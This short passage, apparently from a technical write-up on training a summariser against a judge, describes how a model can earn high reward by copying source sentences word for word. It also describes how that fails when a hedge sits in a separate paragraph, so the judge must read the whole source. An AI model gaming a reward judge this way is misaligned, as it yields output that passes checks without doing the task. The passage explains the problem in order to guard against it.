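A model can also earn a high reward by copying sentences from the source word for word. This is often a good solution because each copied sentence keeps its hedges. It fails for texts like the International Criminal Court's announcement, where the qualification is in a different paragraph from the sentence that needs it. The judge therefore has to read the whole source during training.
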